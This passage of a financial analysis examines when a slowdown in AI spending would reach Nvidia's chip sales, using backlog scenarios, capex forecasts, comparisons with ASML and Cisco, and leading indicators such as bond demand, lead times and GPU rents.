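Nvidia would also find it harder than ASML did to fill a gap with Chinese orders, because it no longer counts on selling data centre processors to China.

Nvidia faces more competition than ASML does in EUV machines, but while wafers and memory are scarce, no rival can quickly supply a large customer that leaves Nvidia's queue. That would change once supply caught up.

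Accelerators differ most from gaming cards in how they reach the customer. Server builders assemble Nvidia's racks mainly for particular data centres, so large stocks are less likely to build up in warehouses. A cloud company could still end up with a surplus in its own data centres if it installed chips before anyone had rented them, but Nvidia says customers are using its equipment fully.

Nvidia's payment arrangements are closer to Cisco's than to ASML's. ASML is often paid before it delivers, while Nvidia gives some customers longer to pay and, like the telecoms equipment makers, supports others with credit.

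Nvidia is also growing much faster than ASML was, so it would work through a backlog sooner. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, while ASML's grew 14% in 2022 and Cisco's grew 55% in the year before its fall. Cisco's inventory charge equalled a third of the revenue from its best quarter. A third of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter would be about $39 billion, or a tenth of its supply commitments.

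If a single hyperscaler delayed its purchases while chips were still scarce, the result would probably resemble ASML's experience in 2023. If investors stopped funding AI labs and neoclouds, the result would look more like Cisco's experience in 2001. However, the hyperscalers' good credit makes a fall as fast as Cisco's less likely.

### Where four cases prove too little

ASML is the only one of the four cases in which a backlog caused a long delay. It was a sole supplier with a very large backlog and profitable customers, and its orders recovered within about a year. We can't tell from one company which of these factors mattered most. If ASML's orders had stayed low through 2024, its delay might have been quite different.

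The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Cisco and Nvidia's gaming business are well known because their sales collapsed. A maker whose customers cut orders for a few months and then returned would rarely become well known, so sudden falls may be less common than this list suggests.

The dates are also uncertain. ASML published its new orders every quarter in these years, but the starting dates for Cisco and Nvidia depend on what executives said afterwards, and customers may have begun to cut back earlier. An error of one quarter matters little for ASML's delay of five quarters, but it would be longer than Cisco's whole delay.

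None of these makers sold mainly to customers who first had to spend years securing land and power. A router needs only rack space and power, and a gaming card needs a PC. An AI company with a nearly finished data centre has a stronger reason to complete its purchase, so accelerator sales could hold up longer than Cisco's did. The cloud companies that paused in 2018 were adding a modest number of GPUs to data centres they already had. In 2026, companies are building whole sites around the chips, and no earlier hardware bust shows how many of those sites their owners would finish if spending slowed.

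## When would a slowdown reach chip sales, and what would show it first?

Forecasters in late 2026 expect spending on AI chips to grow fast through 2027 and then much more slowly. None of the main forecasts shows total spending falling in any year it covers. But if customers cut their orders in January 2027, Nvidia's sales could start to fall anytime from summer 2027 to summer 2028, depending mostly on how many existing orders they kept.

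### What the forecasts count

Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75%, from about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 to about $741 billion in fiscal 2028. EconoTimes reported that Kress repeated the 75% figure on 1 December.

Hyperscalers publish guidance, their official spending forecasts, only for the current year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the October figures for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. For 2027, Amazon said only that it expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google only that it expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars together that year.

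The table adds four outside forecasts. The bank UBS made its estimates in July (Masoni (2026), *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, covers nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). SemiAnalysis counts only spending on accelerators, from all makers, and cut its forecast on 13 November (456X Semi-AI (2026), *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*). Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, combines hyperscalers and neoclouds. Its December figures come from 何 (2026), *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*.

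| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, November | Its own revenue, in the fiscal years that end the following January | $424 billion | $741 billion (+75%) | None |
| Kress, August | Capex of the five largest hyperscalers | Nearly $800 billion | $1.3 trillion (over +60%) | None |
| Company guidance, October | Capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | $720 billion to $740 billion | More, no figure | None |
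| UBS, July | Hyperscalers' capex | $673 billion (+76%) | $841 billion (+25%) | $892 billion (+6%) |
| TrendForce, October | Capex of nine cloud companies | $957 billion (+106%) | Over $1.5 trillion (+60%) | None |
| SemiAnalysis, November | Spending on accelerators | $392 billion | $627 billion (+60%) | $758 billion (+21%) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Capex of hyperscalers and neoclouds | No figure | About +40% | High single digits |

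Much of the spread in the 2026 column comes from which companies each forecaster includes and what it counts as capex. For example, a FactSet estimate of nearly $800 billion included finance leases and customers' prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

### Where the forecasts conflict

Nvidia's revenue can grow faster than its customers' capex. If capex grew 40% and Nvidia's revenue grew 75%, Nvidia's share of that spending would have to rise by a quarter. Part of that increase is plausible, because chips make up a larger share of a data centre's cost than they did a few years ago, and companies that paid for buildings in 2026 will be filling them in 2027. Nvidia also sells to governments and ordinary businesses, which Bloomberg Intelligence leaves out. With Kress's figure for capex growth, Nvidia's share would barely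 have to rise.

The UBS forecast is the most pessimistic about capex and also the oldest. The four companies' guidance for 2026 is already about 8% above it. If they spent $841 billion in 2027, as UBS expected, that would be only about 15% more than they now expect to spend in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what Amazon and Google have told investors.

Analysts have often set their capex forecasts too low. Between August 2025 and February 2026, they raised their forecasts of 2027 spending at the 14 largest listed data centre developers by 56% (BNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed*). A forecast of 6% growth two years ahead may therefore reflect analysts' caution more than buyers' plans. But the upward revisions are getting smaller. JPMorgan Private Bank found that three large cloud companies spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter of 2026, and that the rise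 in forecasts for the next 12 months was the smallest since late 2023, according to 阿尔法工场's *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识* (2026).

Nvidia and SemiAnalysis disagree most sharply. SemiAnalysis left its 2026 estimate of accelerator spending almost unchanged but cut its forecast by 19% for 2027, 28% for 2028, 41% for 2029 and 40% for 2030. It still expects growth every year, but only 5% in 2029. It cut its forecast for Nvidia's computing revenue more deeply, by 22%, 39%, 56% and 66% for the same four years, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026).

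The dollar totals can't be compared directly. SemiAnalysis's $392 billion for all makers in 2026 is about what Nvidia alone should earn from data centres in fiscal 2027, so it must leave out much of what Nvidia sells, such as networking equipment. The growth rates are easier to compare. Before the cut, SemiAnalysis expected total accelerator spending to grow 96% in 2027, 37% in 2028 and 28% in 2029. If it had expected Nvidia to grow at the same rates, its new figures would mean that Nvidia's computing revenue grows about 53% in 2027 and 7% in 2028, then falls 8% in 2029. Four days later, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%.

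SemiAnalysis gave most weight to slower revenue growth at the AI labs and to more cautious lenders and investors. It also considered the US midterm elections, after which it expects delays to 5.8 gigawatts of data centres due between mid-2027 and mid-2028. At Huang's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, that capacity could hold $232 billion of Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia would lose that revenue in fiscal 2028 only if no other customer with a finished building took the chips.

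Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capex for 2027 to 2030 from $1.27 trillion to about $755 billion, and lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%. *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026) reported that the analysts attributed the cuts to financing and permits, not weaker demand. But 何 reported that one of the analysts, Mandeep Singh, listed accelerating demand among the conditions that had favoured neoclouds until mid-2026, and said nearly all of them had since weakened.

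The cut is about $129 billion a year. If two thirds of that would have gone on chips, chip makers would lose about $86 billion of orders a year, roughly as much as Nvidia's whole unfilled demand. If neoclouds only lack money, Nvidia could probably replace the orders, because hyperscalers would buy the chips instead. If demand for computing is weakening too, Nvidia would have little unfilled demand left to protect its sales from the next cut.

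### The pace Nvidia needs

Without its extra week, Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter is about $121 billion, 4% more than in the October quarter. Nvidia allows for a margin of 3% either way, which would put growth between 1% and 7%. If Nvidia beat this forecast by about 7%, as it did its last one, growth would be about 12%.

To reach $741 billion in the year after that, Nvidia's sales would have to grow about 18% every quarter, from $121 billion to roughly $142 billion, $168 billion, $198 billion and $233 billion. A 15% price rise in February would cover most of the first increase. The later increases depend on more chips and on customers having powered buildings to put them in.

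### If customers cut their orders in January 2027

The backlog formula can use these figures to estimate when a slowdown would reach chip sales. The three cases in the table are illustrations with invented orders, because Nvidia publishes neither its backlog nor its new orders. They assume that Nvidia could deliver $142 billion to $233 billion a quarter in fiscal 2028, as its forecast requires, and no more than $233 billion a quarter after that. The cases differ in how much of the backlog customers kept on 1 February 2027 and how much they ordered in each later quarter.

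| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog that customers keep | $100 billion | $300 billion | $550 billion |
| New orders per quarter | $50 billion | $75 billion | $100 billion |
| Sales, February to April 2027 | $142 billion | $142 billion | $142 billion |
| Sales, May to July 2027 | $58 billion | $168 billion | $168 billion |
| Sales, August to October 2027 | $50 billion | $198 billion | $198 billion |
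| Sales, November 2027 to January 2028 | $50 billion | $92 billion | $233 billion |
| Sales, February to April 2028 | $50 billion | $75 billion | $233 billion |
| Sales, May to July 2028 | $50 billion | $75 billion | $176 billion |
| Nvidia reports the first fall in | Late August 2027 | Late February 2028 | Late August 2028 |

(The reporting months follow Nvidia's usual calendar.)

Sales rise in the first quarter in every case. They would fall in that quarter only if customers kept less than about $70 billion of the backlog while placing $50 billion of new orders a quarter. Nvidia would report that fall in May 2027.

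In the middle case, Nvidia would announce record sales in November 2027, ten months after its customers cut back. Revenue for fiscal 2028 would be about $600 billion, 42% more than the year before, even though sales would more than halve in the last quarter. Annual figures would not show a fall until early 2029.

Nvidia forecasts sales one quarter ahead, which might give investors three months' warning of a slowdown. But Cisco's forecast in early 2001 gave almost no warning that its sales were about to collapse.

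The low case resembles Cisco's bust, and the high case is closer to ASML's five-quarter delay. In late 2026 the low case looks the least likely. Hyperscalers alone bought $60 billion of data centre products from Nvidia in the October quarter, so total orders could fall to $50 billion only if hyperscalers cut back too, and in October they were still planning to spend more. Whether the middle or high case is more likely depends on how much of Nvidia's backlog its customers would keep, which outsiders can't observe.

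All three cases start when orders fall. If buyers instead began by planning fewer sites in January, their chip orders could hold up for several more quarters while they filled the buildings already under construction.

### The autumn sell-off

Investors sold AI shares heavily in the autumn of 2026, while chip sales kept rising. In mid-October, Barclays downgraded three makers of servers and storage, and Gartner, a research firm, warned that demand from businesses and consumers wasn't supporting the spending on data centres (Kobie, 2026, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*). Gartner estimated that $3.5 trillion of spending was at risk of write-downs (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). On 5 November the main index of American chip shares fell 12.2%, its worst day since April 2025, according to 阿尔法工场.

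By 17 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen more than 36% in a month. That day the company reported revenue almost $7 billion above analysts' expectations, and its forecast for the next quarter was also higher than theirs (Oreskovic).

The shares could fall while sales rose because a share price depends on profits many years ahead, whereas the October quarter's sales came from orders placed months earlier. Investors who sold could therefore be right that profits will weaken by 2028, even if sales keep growing for the next three quarters.

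A fall in share prices can also be a false signal. Chip shares fell almost 18% between June and the middle of July, but Nvidia's revenue then grew 20% in the October quarter. Jurrien Timmer of Fidelity told Masoni that the leading technology shares fell 20% to 30% several times in the late 1990s before resuming their rise. Some of Nvidia's fall also had nothing to do with demand, since Huang resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him ten days later.

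Which companies' shares rose and which fell is more informative than the fall itself. On 7 December, as the Bloomberg Intelligence forecast circulated, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all rose while CoreWeave, Oracle, Nebius and IREN fell, according to Prior. Investors seemed worried about which companies could pay for data centres. But a rise in hyperscalers' shares is not reassuring for chip makers. Alexis Bossard, a fund manager at Edmond de Rothschild, argued in July that hyperscalers would benefit once they stopped raising their capex, but that this would be bad for chip companies.

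### Signs, from earliest to latest

A slowdown that began with money would probably reach the signs in this table in roughly the order shown.

| Sign | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand for AI companies' bonds | Much weaker than in February |
| AI labs' revenue | Growing more slowly |
| Hyperscalers' capex guidance | Slightly lower for 2026, higher for 2027 |
| Lead times | Still long |
| Rents for GPUs | Disputed |
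| Memory prices | Rising |
| Nvidia's inventory | In line with its costs in July |
| Chip sales | At a record |

The indicators that should weaken first in a slowdown have weakened, but those that should weaken last have not. This could be the start of a slowdown or a temporary scare about funding.

Investors' bids for Big Tech's bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July, according to Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, whom Masoni cited. This "cover ratio" can mislead because it also falls when companies offer more bonds and bids stay the same, and companies did offer more. The St. Louis Fed found that data centre builders' net borrowing rose from an average of $3.2 billion a quarter to $30.2 billion between late 2024 and mid-2026 (阿尔法工场).

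The fall in new borrowing since then is stronger evidence of a slowdown. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI debt in June and $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. September may have been unusual, but in December some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 18%, compared with 5% for US government bonds. Instead of borrowing more, CoreWeave sold $3 billion of shares to the trading firm Jane Street (中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026)).

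Hyperscalers now depend on lenders more than before. Fitzgerald calculated that free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion a year at the four largest and was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. The hyperscalers' credit is still good, but a rise in borrowing costs would affect their budgets as well as the neoclouds'.

AI labs usually report annualised recurring revenue, which is roughly the latest month's subscriptions and usage multiplied by 12. SemiAnalysis found that the labs added less of it in the third quarter of 2026 than before, though their revenue was still rising. SemiAnalysis expects more from the labs than most analysts do, but it cut its forecast because lenders go by the average expectation. A slowdown at the labs is a false alarm if they are short of chips, since they can't charge for answers they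 have no capacity to produce. A price increase or a delayed model could also slow growth for one quarter.

Capex guidance is less precise than it looks. Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October, but it attributed the cut to late deliveries of capacity by other companies. Subtracting what the four largest spenders had spent by September from their guidance leaves about $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, close to the $210 billion they spent in the third. This is weak evidence that growth has stopped, because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending while Fitzgerald's total for Amazon includes finance leases, and the guidance from Google and Meta implies large increases. Formal figures for 2027 should come with the next annual results, in early 2027, and will be a much better test than phrases such as "meaningfully more".

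Guidance can also be falsely reassuring, because companies can spend more on the same machines without buying more computing. TrendForce raised its forecast of capex growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, but higher equipment costs account for some of the spending, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

Lead times should shorten as customers leave the queue. In November, companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years, even as analysts trimmed their spending forecasts (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). But lead times also shorten when factories expand, in which case sales rise. They can also stay long because duplicate orders overstate demand.

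GPU rents fall quickly when data centres have spare capacity, but they also normally fall over time because each new generation makes older chips less valuable. The hourly rent for a given GPU can fall by half or more over five years, according to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*. A useful comparison therefore uses chips of the same age or the price of a fixed amount of computing.

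In December, Elon Musk claimed that rents were rising for large clusters and falling for small ones. Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip maker Cerebras, disagreed and said that more expensive memory was pushing up prices across the market (Prior). Feldman has a commercial interest in saying so. If he is right, rising rents partly reflect the cost of memory and are weaker evidence of demand.

Memory prices affect every accelerator. They were still rising in December, but SemiAnalysis expects high-bandwidth memory to become cheaper as supply catches up, and it cut its forecast of 2028 shipments by 30%. A fall in price caused only by new factories would not indicate a slowdown. In the present shortage, a rise can be just as misleading. According to Kobie, Barclays argued in October that strong sales of servers to ordinary businesses reflected the cost of memory more than a move to AI.

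Rising inventory is a late sign of a slowdown, and inventory can also rise for good reasons, such as Nvidia stocking parts for Vera Rubin. Google's third-quarter cash flow was weaker partly because it bought inventory for its new business of selling TPU systems. Nvidia's figures are harder to use than usual because it had not filed its full accounts for the October quarter by early December, and it disclosed that a board investigation had found problems with its financial controls. Longer payment terms are another late sign and would appear in the same accounts.

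Chip sales come last. By the time they fall, buyers may have changed their minds a year or more before.

### Chip sales as a measure of AI investment

Economists also use AI spending to estimate what companies expect to gain from AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Companies had forecast about $755 billion for 2026, and the paper estimates $1.09 trillion for 2027.

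It assumes that companies keep investing until the last dollar only just pays for itself. The AI sector's output in the model is

Y = z^(1−α) K^α

where K is its capital, z its productivity and α the share of its output that goes to the owners of capital. The best amount of capital rises in proportion to z, so a jump in the capital that companies want reveals a jump in the productivity they expect. To justify the spending planned through 2027, AI productivity would have to be about 2.7 times as high. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. The paper's more dramatic scenarios, with up to 58 points, need further jumps.

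This method shows what companies expected when they committed the money. The paper appeared in June 2026, before investors turned cautious. Its 2027 figure is a forecast based on companies' disclosed contracts, leases and plans. UBS's figure for 2027, published a month later, was almost a quarter lower. If companies spend less than $1.09 trillion, the same model will imply a smaller jump in productivity.

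Chip sales can also make owners seem more optimistic than they are, because the owner of a half-finished site weighs its expected value against only the remaining cost. In the earlier example, the owner would buy $40 billion of chips for a site it expected to be worth only $50 billion. An economist who assumed that the whole project would at least break even would conclude that the owner expected the site to be worth at least $60 billion, its full cost.

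During a shortage the error runs the other way, because unfilled demand doesn't appear in the sales figures.

Sales are also a poor measure of growth in computing power, because prices change. SemiAnalysis expects accelerator spending to grow 21% in 2028 and 5% in 2029, while the total area of silicon in those chips grows 80% and 57%. On those figures, buyers would pay about a third less per unit of area each year. Computing power would probably grow faster than area, since newer chips usually do more with the same silicon. Estimating 2029 computing growth from revenue would therefore give about 5%, when the true figure would probably be well above 50%. In 2026 and 2027, higher memory prices instead make revenue overstate the growth.

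Still, chip sales have one advantage over capex as a measure of AI spending. A hyperscaler that rents from a neocloud counts the rent as a running cost, not capex, so economists have to add the neocloud's own capex. Wachter and Wachter put the capex of xAI and four neoclouds at $38 billion in 2025, on top of their five companies' $381 billion. Nvidia's sales include each chip once, whichever kind of company ends up with it, but they leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

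Both measures also need to be matched to the date when customers decided to buy. When Nvidia reports the last sales from its AWS agreement in 2028, those sales will reflect what Amazon expected of AI in 2026.
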